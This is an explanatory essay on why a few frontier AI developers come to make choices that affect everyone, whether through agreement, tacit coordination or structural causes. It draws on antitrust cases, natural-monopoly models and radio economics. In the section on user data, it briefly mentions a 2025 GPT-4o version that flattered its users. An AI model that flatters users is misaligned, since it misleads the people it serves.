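# How a few AI developers come to decide for everyone, with or without coordination

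## Who decides, and what would count as coordination

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Frontier developers are the few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, that train such models at or near the highest level of capability available. Their choices affect people who have never bought anything from them. If a model handles Yoruba badly, so will every product that other firms build on it. The subject here is this concentration of decisions, in which a few actors make choices that bind or affect many people, whatever the actors' market shares. Frontier developers often make similar choices. They may have agreed to do so, or costs, incentives and imitation may have led each of them to those choices separately.

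### How a foundation model is made

The field is already narrow before any developer makes a decision, because a few companies dominate the supply of chips for training AI. Training takes many thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of them, though Google and Amazon also design their own. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites descriptions of TSMC's position as a near monopoly and of ASML's as a "near-total monopoly".

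The chips are in data centres, many of the largest of which belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies rent computing power to others, including AI developers they compete with. Microsoft also owns a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so one company can be a developer's supplier, shareholder and rival at once.

Next the developer assembles a training corpus, the text and other material from which the model learns. Much of it is web pages, which developers collect themselves or take from public archives such as the nonprofit Common Crawl's. They add books, computer code, licensed material and text generated by other models. Staff write filters to remove duplicates, spam and other material they judge poor, and they decide how much of each language and subject to keep.

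In the longest phase of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of words. A later phase uses human ratings and automatically graded tasks to shape how the model answers and acts. The cost of a training run is sunk, meaning that a company that leaves the market cannot get it back.

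Before release, the developer tests the model for usefulness and for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The company also decides how to release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access. Others, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

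Four decisions along this chain matter most to people outside it:

- **Training data:** whose writing the model learns from, and on what terms.
- **Languages:** how well the model serves speakers of low-resource languages, those with little digital text or few tools, however many people speak them.
- **Investment:** where money, chips and researchers go, and so which kinds of AI anyone builds at all.
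- **Acceptable risk:** how much chance of serious harm a company tolerates before it delays or withholds a model.

The reasons for a shared answer may differ from one decision to the next.

### Three routes to the same price

Economists have studied this problem most closely with prices. Petrol is a convenient case because the product is nearly the same at every pump.

Station operators in four Quebec towns fixed the price of gasoline by telephone. Boyer (2022), who wrote the economic report that prosecutors used, describes the case in *The Retail Gasoline Price-Fixing Cartel in Quebec*. Investigators listened to the operators' calls from early 2004 to June 2006, so they had direct proof of an agreement. The Competition Bureau's *Irving pleads guilty in Quebec gasoline cartel case* (2017) reports charges against 39 individuals and 15 companies, fines of more than $4 million, and prison terms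 totalling 54 months for six people. The operators had to keep talking because drivers switch readily to a cheaper station nearby, so each operator stood to gain by quietly undercutting the rest. A cartel of this kind typically needs re-establishing more than once a week. Explicit agreement like this, in which rivals communicate and commit themselves to act together, is usually called collusion when it restrains competition.

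Petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, reached a comparable result without any known discussion between them. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) examined every station's daily price over roughly 15 years. A state scheme requires each retailer to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and then hold them for 24 hours. The government publishes all the prices, so rivals can see every cut. BP, the largest retailer with about 22 percent of stations, led the market towards price rises on Thursdays and tested price changes to see who would follow. Over about three years, its main rivals came to join it in raising prices every Thursday and cutting them by two cents a litre each day in between.

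The average margin over the wholesale price rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were also growing in other Australian cities, and after allowing for that, Byrne and de Roos estimate that the rise specific to Perth was between 1.00 and 3.49 cents, depending on the sample. The pattern fits tacit coordination, in which rivals hold to a joint outcome without communicating because each expects the others to respond if it deviates. But the line between tacit coordination and communication is not sharp. Byrne and de Roos interpret BP's price moves as messages to its rivals, and they concede that they cannot rule out phone calls.

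In the ordinary case, the price of crude oil rises, wholesale prices follow, and every station in town raises its price. No owner needs to contact the others or even check their prices. The cause is structural, meaning that some feature of costs, demand, law or incentives leads separate actors to an outcome that none of them had to arrange. Simple imitation belongs in this category too. A station that starts selling coffee because the neighbour's coffee sells well is not coordinating with the neighbour.

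In all three cases, a driver would see similar prices everywhere. Researchers can learn more by first accounting for costs the stations share. Byrne and de Roos subtracted the wholesale price, because more expensive crude explains a higher price at the pump but not a doubled margin. Boyer compared the Quebec towns with places where investigators had found no cartel. In Sherbrooke, the standard deviation of prices across stations fell from 1.02 cents a litre before 2001 to 0.44 afterwards, while in central Montreal it rose from 1.98 to 2.79. Such comparisons can make a common cost an unlikely explanation, but they are much worse at distinguishing conversation from silent coordination, for which the Quebec prosecutors had wiretaps.

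### Where competition law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on the subject, prohibits any "contract, combination, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Companies do not break it merely by behaving alike. The classic authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954). The owner of the Crest, a modern suburban cinema in Baltimore, asked the big film distributors one by one for newly released films. All refused and kept those films for eight downtown cinemas. They gave much the same reasons, including that the Crest's drawing area was less than a tenth of a downtown cinema's.

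The crucial question for the Court was whether the refusals came from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". A jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but such behaviour does not conclusively prove one and is not itself an offence. The Court upheld the jury's verdict for the distributors, even though courts had already found that the same companies had conspired over film releases elsewhere.

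The word "tacit" can mislead here, because in law a tacit agreement is still an agreement, though unspoken. Being aware that rivals will respond is not an agreement. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful by itself.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) extended the point to the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers had sued four regional companies that allegedly controlled at least 90 percent of local service in the 48 contiguous states. Each company had obstructed new entrants in its own region and stayed out of the others' regions. The Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own reason to resist newcomers, whatever the others did, and as former monopolists they were plausibly "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing".

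To proceed, a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement. One example the Court gave is parallel behaviour that would probably not result from chance or from "independent responses to common stimuli". Another, which both sides accepted, is a complex and unprecedented change in pricing that several competitors make at the same time for no other discernible reason.

EU law reaches somewhat further. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) define an agreement as a concurrence of wills to cooperate. Article 101 also covers a concerted practice, in which companies have reached no agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. A concerted practice requires concertation between the companies, subsequent conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. Companies may adapt intelligently to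 what their rivals do. But they may not have contact, even indirect, that is likely to influence a rival's commercial strategy, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

The standard of proof is high, as the European Court of Justice showed in *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), usually known as *Wood Pulp*. The Commission had found that forty pulp producers and three trade associations had coordinated prices. Producers had announced the same prices at almost the same time, quarter after quarter, and the Commission thought this was impossible unless they were constantly sharing information.

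Experts appointed by the Court found that the market itself could explain the parallel prices. Buyers told their suppliers what competitors were charging, some agents worked for several producers, and the trade press was active, so news of a price spread within days or even hours. Prices stayed the same because a producer could expect the others to match a cut and could expect to lose customers if it raised its price. The experts also pointed to evidence against a cartel: outsiders supplied about 40 percent of consumption, market shares shifted, and there were no production quotas. The Court annulled the finding on announced prices, because parallel conduct proves concertation only where concertation is "the only plausible explanation".

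Those experts described something close to tacit coordination, but they regarded it as the normal operation of the market. A court's finding of no offence therefore does not show that each company acted without regard to its rivals. Some explicit agreements are also lawful. Felstead explains that US courts usually condemn, without a detailed inquiry, agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An agreed pause in AI development might count as a restriction of output.

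Market concentration is even weaker evidence of coordination. The four telephone companies together held nearly the whole market, and the Court still saw no reason to infer a conspiracy. Under US law, a monopoly is likewise illegal only if the company gained or kept its power improperly.

A short list of companies is also not enough evidence to conclude that catastrophe will follow. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the path from an initial failure to human extinction or permanent disempowerment into steps, and argue that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. They write about AI risk in general, not market structure, but the same caution applies here. Even if a handful of companies decide how much risk is acceptable, one would still have to show that they decide badly, that harm follows, and that nobody can stop or repair it.

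### Telling the explanations apart

To judge whether companies are coordinating, it helps to ask whether one of them would gain by departing from the common course if its rivals did not respond. A Perth station would have gained by undercutting the others, so either an agreement or the expectation of a response held it back. By contrast, a station that kept its old price after crude oil rose would have earned less on every litre. The same test applies to a race between AI developers. If a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to rivals that carried on as before, incentives are enough to explain why nobody slows down.

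| Explanation | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Messages, minutes or testimony that record a commitment; a sudden joint change with no outside trigger; conduct that harms a company unless its rivals do the same | Companies with no contact make the same choice |
| Tacit coordination | Rivals can quickly see each other's choices; a company that departs meets a response; departing would pay if nobody responded | Choices stay secret; departures go unanswered |
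| Structural cause | Companies change course after a shared change in costs, demand or law; outsiders in the same position choose alike; departing would not pay even if nobody responded | Outsiders in the same position choose differently; the common course outlasts its supposed cause |

The four decisions differ in how visible they are. Developers publish safety frameworks and release dates, so each can see roughly how cautious the others are. They usually keep the make-up of their training data secret, so rivals have little to monitor and tacit coordination over data is harder to sustain.

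Contact between the companies, however, is publicly known. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit for AI safety, though Felstead notes that few details of its information-sharing arrangement are public. Membership alone proves little, and in *Twombly* the U.S. Supreme Court mocked the idea that belonging to the same trade association points to a conspiracy. Evidence of agreement would have to connect the contact to a particular decision. Developers outside the Forum, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are a useful comparison, as the outside producers were in *Wood Pulp*. If they draw on the same data and neglect the same languages as its members do, the Forum can hardly be the main reason.

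The lack of public evidence of an agreement is weak evidence that none exists. Justice Stevens made a related objection in his *Twombly* dissent: the customers had alleged an agreement, and the Court dismissed their case before the companies even had to deny it. People who study AI developers from outside are in much the same position as those customers. They have published documents, market figures and the models themselves, but no power to demand internal messages. They can more easily show that an agreement was unnecessary than that none existed.

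## Economic models of why there are few frontier developers

To find out whether a market can end up with few companies without an agreement among them, economists assume that each company acts separately for its own profit and calculate how many could cover their costs. If the cost of getting started is high relative to the size of the market, only a few companies could, and sometimes only one.

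### When one producer is cheapest

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. The condition is that, however two companies might divide the production between them,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Economists call costs subadditive when one company can produce a given output for less than several companies could by splitting it. Suppose an AI model costs $100 million to train and one cent for each question it answers. One company answering ten billion questions spends $200 million, half on training and half on answers. If two companies each train such a model and answer five billion questions, they spend $300 million between them, because they pay for training twice.

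Economists once defined natural monopoly more strictly. In Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook, an industry qualified only if its average cost fell over the relevant range of demand, and economists used that approach until the end of the 1970s, according to Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*. Few real industries fit a strict definition. McNish (2026) complains that natural monopoly became a "unicorn" that economists could describe in theory but never find, and proposes a five-part test for deciding which services governments should regulate as natural monopolies.

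Even where the cost condition holds, the number of companies still depends on what each could earn by entering.

### How many companies can cover their costs

Take a market in which the price falls in a straight line as total output rises: price = a − bQ. Every company pays the same cost c for each unit, and each picks its own output to earn as much as possible given what the others produce. If there are n companies, each ends up selling (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units, at a price that exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives what each company earns:

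S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b.

S measures the size of the market, which grows when there are more buyers or when buyers will pay more. The companies in this calculation don't communicate with each other, but each has to predict fairly well what the others will do.

A company also has to pay a sunk cost F before it sells anything. It enters only if it expects to earn at least F, so entry stops at the largest whole number n that is no greater than √(S/F) − 1. With S = 100, the results are:

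| Sunk cost F | Companies that enter | Each one's earnings, before subtracting F | Each one's earnings if one more entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.78 |
| 16 | 1 | 25.00 | 11.11 |

When the sunk cost F is 16, the single company has 9 left after paying it, yet no rival enters, because with two companies each would earn only 11.11, less than the cost of entry. So a lone company can make high profits without keeping rivals out.

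Costs are subadditive in every row, because one company doing all the work would avoid the other companies' sunk costs. Yet nine companies enter when F is 1, so people can agree that AI has the costs of a natural monopoly and still disagree about how many developers will survive.

The table treats F as fixed, like the price of a licence. A larger market then has room for more companies. With F at 4, raising S from 100 to 400 increases the number from four to nine. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why a growing market may still stay concentrated. Companies choose some of their sunk costs, such as advertising and research, in competition with each other. Economists call these costs endogenous. A slightly better product wins more extra sales in a bigger market, so companies spend more on improving their products, and a company that doesn't match its rivals' spending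 loses customers to them. If F rises to 16 as S rises to 400, the number of companies is √(400/16) − 1, which is still four. The extra demand has paid for better products instead of more companies, and buyers may be content with that.

### Scale, feedback and tipping

Much of a frontier developer's training budget is what Sutton calls an endogenous sunk cost, which a company chooses to incur to compete on quality. A company can train a modest model cheaply, but customers will compare it with the best one available. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) gives the fullest economic account of how this affects market structure.

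Economic models of the industry start from its cost structure. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a foundation model, a smaller one each time it adapts the model to a particular use, and a low cost for each answer. This produces economies of scale, meaning that the average cost of an answer falls as the company sells more of them. There are also economies of scope, because the same foundation model can edit prose, plan holidays, check computer code and give health advice. A company that trained a separate model for each of those jobs would pay much more.

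Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems, a fixed cost, roughly tripled every year over about 15 years. If F triples every year in the example above while S stays at 100, the number of companies the market can support falls from nine to four after one year and to two after two years. After three years F is 27, which even a monopolist earning 25 could not cover. But the number of companies depends only on the ratio of S to F, and the market for AI was growing too. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would rise faster.

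Hiring talent adds to the cost of entry. Researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a new company often has to pay more to hire them away from the leaders. Some smaller developers gave up instead. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra suspect that a major reason for this and similar deals was that the market could support fewer and fewer companies.

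A market tips when a lead becomes self-reinforcing and nearly all the customers end up with one company or a few. Many digital platform markets tipped in the 2000s. A pioneer attracted rivals, everyone lost money for years, and eventually most of them dropped out and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra find the comparison with AI only partly convincing. Habit does keep AI users with the product they already use, but network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, are much weaker. A ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins.

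Data can also produce a feedback loop. A developer trains on its users' conversations, the improved product attracts more users, and those users supply more data. But Korinek and Vipra do not consider this the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging company can have the advantage if the benefit of additional data declines quickly enough.

They describe another feedback loop, one that platforms never had. A developer can use its best AI to write code and do research for the next version. When they wrote, AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. If progress does not become difficult too quickly, the leader may draw further ahead with each version until nobody can compete, which could lead to a monopoly even if user data turned out to be worthless.

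None of this had happened by November 2024. The leading products were close substitutes, and Korinek and Vipra thought that developers were competing almost entirely on price and charging barely enough to cover the cost of each answer. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was contestable, meaning that a newcomer could easily enter and displace the leaders, at least "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Few people fit that description, and fierce price competition can itself reduce the number of companies, because prices that cover only the cost of answers leave nothing to pay for training.

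Their other concern is vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production or ties them together by contract. A developer may integrate with its suppliers of chips, cloud computing and data, or with the sellers of products that use its AI, such as office software. Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and competes with it, was also its exclusive cloud provider at the time. A company in that position can deny a rival an essential input or charge too much for it. Korinek and Vipra point out that integration can also benefit customers, because an integrated company does not have to add its own profit margin to a supplier's.

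### The natural-monopoly argument

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) places more weight on the suppliers. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, AI models and applications. Few companies control the first two, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Data centres are extremely expensive to build. Changing cloud provider is so troublesome that some customers have said a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch. Programmers also learn the cloud system that most customers use and write software for it, which attracts more customers.

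For AI models themselves, Narechania and Sitaraman rely on an argument from Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Training is expensive and answering is cheap, so the average computing cost of an answer falls as the number of answers grows. The developer of the first product on the market also gets data from real customers before any rival does, and can use it to improve the product's answers, which brings in more customers and more data. Good training data is expensive to collect and clean, and websites that once gave theirs away have begun to charge for it or restrict access. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore expect that in some fields, and perhaps many, "only one or a few foundation models are likely to emerge".

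Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models will change much. A company that downloads one still needs chips and a cloud to run it at scale, and may have to rent them from a competitor. Some licences also restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required anyone serving more than 700 million users to get its approval. A large company can also profit from software that others have made open. In 2019 Amazon introduced a cloud database service based on the open-source database MongoDB, which Narechania and Sitaraman regard as appropriating the work of MongoDB's developers. Google's Android is also open source, yet smartphone buyers have only two practical choices of operating system.

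### Fast followers and the case against monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that the technology has changed since Narechania and Sitaraman wrote. They also argue that high fixed costs were never enough to create a natural monopoly. If one factory can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants, a second would be wasteful, and competition would prevent either owner from recovering the cost of building. But once demand exceeds the first factory's capacity, a new company may be able to build another more cheaply than the first company could.

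The comparison fits AI badly. A trained model has no capacity limit of its own, because its owner can copy it onto more chips without retraining it. The limit is the supply of chips, which a newcomer also needs.

Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive about the size of the market. A fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with demand, as the ratio of S to F implies. They suggest that a developer might spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users to take in more than $10 billion. On those figures, the cost of training is no great obstacle to rivals. Narechania had similarly conceded that the fixed costs of software are small compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid.

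These sums are rough and come from different years. $1 billion is also too low for F, which must include research and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers operate at a loss, and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research, development and growth. But this research is not optional for a developer that must repeat it for each new model to keep up.

Goldstein and Salib's central argument is about fast followers, companies that stay a little behind the frontier and spend far less. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training costs halve about every eight months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. At that rate, matching it 21 months later should have cost around $16 million. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million.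 Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that anyone can train a model of V3's standard for about $5 million now that the research exists.

Followers also benefit because performance improves slowly, following a power law, as computing power increases. If, for example, an AI model's error falls with the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it, a rival with a tenth of the computing has only about 12 percent more error. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, a second railway could have competed with the first on price within a few years. In AI, they argue, the leaders can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do, and the followers are typically about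 six months behind.

That is a good reason to expect low prices, but it does not imply that there will be many frontier developers. Goldstein and Salib themselves count only three or four. Fast followers may even reduce that number by taking profits that would otherwise pay for frontier training. In the example with S = 100 and F = 4, if followers soon capture three-quarters of what the leaders would have earned, there is room for only one leader instead of four. Followers make their own decisions about data, languages and acceptable risk, but by the time they catch up, a frontier developer has already decided whether to release a new capability and how much to test it first.

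### Whether user data still matter

Goldstein and Salib's second main argument is about the feedback loop between users and data. Developers used to improve their AI mostly by training it on more human writing. They now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, which uses automatically graded tasks. When one of a model's many attempts at a problem succeeds, software adjusts the model's parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. Progress depends on how well engineers design the problems, virtual environments and rewards. Goldstein and Salib think user data are almost irrelevant to this.

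Goldstein and Salib suggest that training too heavily on users' preferences can even make a product less useful, and mention the trouble OpenAI had in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also rejects the fear that control over data will produce monopolies in AI, and warns that early antitrust intervention could harm innovation.

Narechania and Sitaraman had concluded the opposite about reinforcement learning, listing it among the techniques that give the first company an advantage. They had in mind a product that keeps learning from its customers, whereas Goldstein and Salib describe training in artificial environments before release. Both kinds of learning are possible, so the dispute depends on which one developers find more useful. For mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, a large customer base is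 not essential. Goldstein and Salib admit that physical work might be different, because an AI learning to be an electrician might have to watch a person by video and direct their hands. They are not sure that this person would count as a user.

Good training environments also cost money to build, and a company can use them for any number of customers. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken the data loop while adding to the fixed cost a newcomer has to match. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss the loop in which a developer's AI speeds up the developer's own research. That loop does not depend on users, so their argument about data does not apply to it.

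They also argue that if customers want different things, several developers can survive even when a single company could answer every question more cheaply. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one model for programming and another for mathematics.

### A defence of some market power

If the frontier developers do earn unusually high profits, Goldstein and Salib think this might be desirable. A company will not invest in an invention unless it can profit before others copy it, but a company without rivals has little need to invent anything. They draw on the Nobel-winning economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that innovation is greatest when there is some competition but not too much. About four leading developers with followers close behind could be near the best arrangement. The leaders would profit from each advance for a few months, lose the profit to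 cheaper competitors, and need another advance to earn it back.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should do nothing about market power in AI for now. They particularly oppose regulating developers the way electricity companies are regulated, with official control of prices and quality. Because leading researchers disagree about how AI will develop, Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets than have a regulator choose among them.

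Narechania and Sitaraman, by contrast, expect concentration to slow innovation. A company that controls cloud computing can copy the products of smaller firms that depend on it or favour its own, so investors avoid any business it might enter. The evidence does not settle which view is right. AI has improved very quickly with a few companies in the lead, but nobody knows how quickly it would have improved with eight of them, or with independent cloud providers.

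Low profits would not make the developers unimportant either. Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the world economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1 percent as profit because competition is so strong. They describe such companies as "immensely powerful" despite having no monopoly power. Decisions would then be concentrated in a few companies even though those companies lacked market power.

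### Chips, clouds and vertical integration

Goldstein and Salib limit their essay to the market for general-purpose AI models. They leave out chips and cloud computing, and concede that this excludes arguments about vertical integration. They agree that the chip and cloud markets look considerably more concentrated, and that a dominant supplier might capture the gains that developers lose to competition. But they take no position on how long such dominance will last, since AMD, Intel and Google are all trying to compete with Nvidia.

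Narechania and Sitaraman's argument rests mainly on these layers, so the reply does not refute it. In Goldstein and Salib's example, $5 billion of the $6 billion in costs goes on answering users, which largely means paying for chips and data centres. Cheap training is not much use to a follower that cannot get the chips to serve its customers or has to rent them from a competitor. Expensive chips also raise the cost of training. If suppliers' prices pushed F from 1 to 4 in the earlier example, the number of developers would fall from nine to four without any communication between them.

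A follower can escape part of the problem by publishing an open-weight model and letting others pay to run it, and algorithms that need less computing make every developer less dependent on suppliers. Vertical integration also doesn't always protect a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google created a challenger to Nvidia by producing its own chips. They give good reasons to doubt that a single company will control the market for AI models, but much weaker reasons to expect many companies at the frontier.

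### What the number of companies can reveal

These writers all explain why there are few frontier developers without assuming a conspiracy. An agreement on prices would tend to increase their number. When F is 1 in the table, nine companies enter. If companies instead agreed to charge the monopoly price and share the proceeds equally, they would earn 25 in total, enough to cover the sunk costs of 25 companies. An agreement reduces the number only if it keeps others out, for instance by persuading a chip supplier not to serve them.

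The market might support only four developers because the sunk cost F is 4. Or F might be 1, and the four might have shut out five others. Profits would help distinguish these cases, since each company would break even if F were 4 and make a profit of 3 if F were 1. But an outsider would have to know the companies' sunk costs, which they do not fully disclose. Even high profits would not prove that the companies had excluded others, because the single company in the table makes 9 without excluding anybody. The calculation shows that there could be this few frontier developers without any agreement, but it does not rule one out.

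## Models of why separate developers make the same choices

A market with few companies can still offer variety, as when a village's three restaurants serve different cuisines. Four AI developers could likewise train on different material, serve different languages and take different risks. If they don't, the cost of entry cannot fully explain why. They may be pursuing the same customers, copying one another because nobody is sure what works, or taking the same shortcuts because each fears being overtaken. Economists and sociologists developed much of the theory by studying other industries, including radio.

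### Ninety listeners and ten

*Program Patterns and Preferences, and the Workability of Competition in Radio Broadcasting* (Steiner, 1952) models what competing stations would choose to broadcast. Wildman and Owen explain its assumptions in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*. In the model, every programme belongs to one distinct type. Listeners who like a type regard all programmes of that type as equally good, so the stations that broadcast it share the audience. Advertisers pay for the number of listeners, and each station picks the type that will bring it the most listeners.

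Suppose 90 listeners want type A and 10 want type B. The first station broadcasts A and gets all 90. The second also broadcasts A, because half of A's audience is 45 listeners and all of B's is only ten. Even the eighth station gets 11.25 listeners by broadcasting A. The ninth is indifferent, since it would get ten either way. If it chooses A, the tenth station broadcasts B, because a tenth of A's audience is only nine. So B's fans may have to wait for a tenth station, even if the owners never discuss what to broadcast.

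One owner of two stations would serve both groups, because a second A station would only take listeners from the owner's first, while a B station would add ten listeners. Steiner therefore thought a monopoly might serve radio listeners better than competition.

The cost of running a station changes the result. If it equals the advertising revenue from eight listeners, competition produces eleven A stations and one B station, while a single owner would run one of each. If it equals the revenue from twelve listeners, competition produces seven stations, all broadcasting A. A single owner wouldn't serve B either, because the revenue from its ten listeners wouldn't cover the cost of the station.

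The case for monopoly also depends on B's fans switching off when they can't get B. If they would put up with A instead, the single owner can reach all 100 people with one station and has no reason to open another. Wildman and Owen call such a programme a "common denominator". Competing stations would eventually serve B's fans better, though in this example it might take eleven of them. Beebe's *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (1977) gave counterexamples to Steiner's result. It concluded that the best market structure depends on what viewers prefer and how many channels are available, according to Cunningham and Alexander's *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising* (2002).

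Advertisers pay for the number of listeners, regardless of how much each one cares about the programme. Suppose stations charged their listeners instead, and each of A's fans would pay $1 and each of B's fans $10. Serving B would then bring in $100 and serving A only $90, so the first station would choose B. Michael Spence and Bruce Owen showed in 1977 that charging viewers reduces the bias against small audiences with strong preferences, though it doesn't remove it. In their model, no two programmes are exact copies, but competitors still concentrate on the parts of the market with the most viewers. AI developers earn much of their money from subscriptions and usage charges, which gives them some reason to consider how strongly customers want a product. But people with little money can't pay much, however badly they need it.

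### Who benefits from whom

In the example, B's fans are better off when there are more of them. If B had 20 fans, the fifth station would serve them. But if B still had ten fans and A had 190 instead of 90, B's fans might have to wait for the twentieth station. Economists use the term "preference externality" for the benefit that people get from others in the same market who share their tastes.

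In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (2003) looked for this effect in 247 US radio markets. Larger markets had more stations and people listened more, but tastes differed sharply between Black and white listeners and between Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners. In an earlier version of the study, Waldfogel (1999) found that a larger Black population led to more stations aimed at Black listeners and a larger share of Black people listening. A larger white population had no such effect, and may have reduced both. Small groups therefore got less variety, even where the overall market was large.

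This need not mean the market treated small groups worse than it should have, because a station for a few people costs about as much as a station for many. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) estimated how much weight the actual mix of stations implicitly gave each group's listening. The weight was two to three times higher for white listeners than for Black listeners, and 1.5 to 2 times higher for non-Hispanic than for Hispanic listeners. The gap was smaller for Hispanic listeners partly because they listened more than Black listeners did to stations aimed at other groups.

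*Race and radio* (2001) found evidence that policies promoting minority ownership of radio stations increased the amount of programming aimed at minorities. This suggests that ownership, as well as audience size, affects what stations broadcast. Stations that neglect the same group may therefore do so partly because their owners are alike, and the same could be true of AI developers.

### From stations to languages

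Unlike a station, which can broadcast only one programme at a time, a single AI model can handle many languages. A developer can add Yoruba without dropping English, so its decision depends on how much Yoruba would add to its costs and revenue. The costs include finding or commissioning text, paying speakers to rate answers, and testing whether safeguards work in that language. Some of what an AI model learns in one language carries over to others, which makes each addition cheaper.

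Suppose adding a language costs $6 million and its speakers would pay $10 million for a model that handles it well. The first developer to add it makes $4 million. A second would have to share the revenue and would lose money. This competition should produce some variety, with different companies serving different small languages. If the speakers would pay only $5 million, no developer adds the language, even if the developers never communicate. When audits find that every leading model is weak in the same languages, the simplest explanation to rule out is that the revenue from adding them wouldn't cover the cost.

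Many speakers of low-resource languages also read English, French or another widely used language, which then becomes the common denominator. Suppose that $7 million of the $10 million would come from people who would use English if their own language were missing. A single developer would gain only $3 million by adding the language, less than the $6 million it would cost. If four developers shared those customers equally, each would earn $1.75 million from them. The first to add the language could earn the whole $10 million, a gain of $8.25 million, which would justify the cost. A monopoly over AI might therefore serve small languages worse than competition would, the reverse of Steiner's result.

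A preference externality still operates among speakers of the same language. When more Hausa speakers go online, they bring in more revenue, and their writing makes Hausa cheaper to add to a model. More English speakers do little for Hausa speakers. An open-weight model can help because a university or a small company can adapt it to Hausa without paying for the original training.

The comparison with radio fits investment better. A chip can run only one job at a time, and a researcher improving a model's programming ability isn't working on something else. If programming is the largest market, three or four developers may all put their best people on it, just as the first eight stations all broadcast A.

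### Copying under uncertainty

Sociologists have another explanation, which doesn't require companies to know what customers want. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike for three reasons: pressure from governments and funders, imitation when people are uncertain, and the norms of a profession. They called the resulting sameness isomorphism.

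*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes one of DiMaggio and Powell's cases, WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had cut the station's government funding, and its managers had reason not to upset critics in Washington. Their consultants looked at the station's many small, autonomous departments and recommended a more top-down structure to make it seem modern. The station came to resemble other broadcasters. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the firms spread the same few models of organisation around the country.

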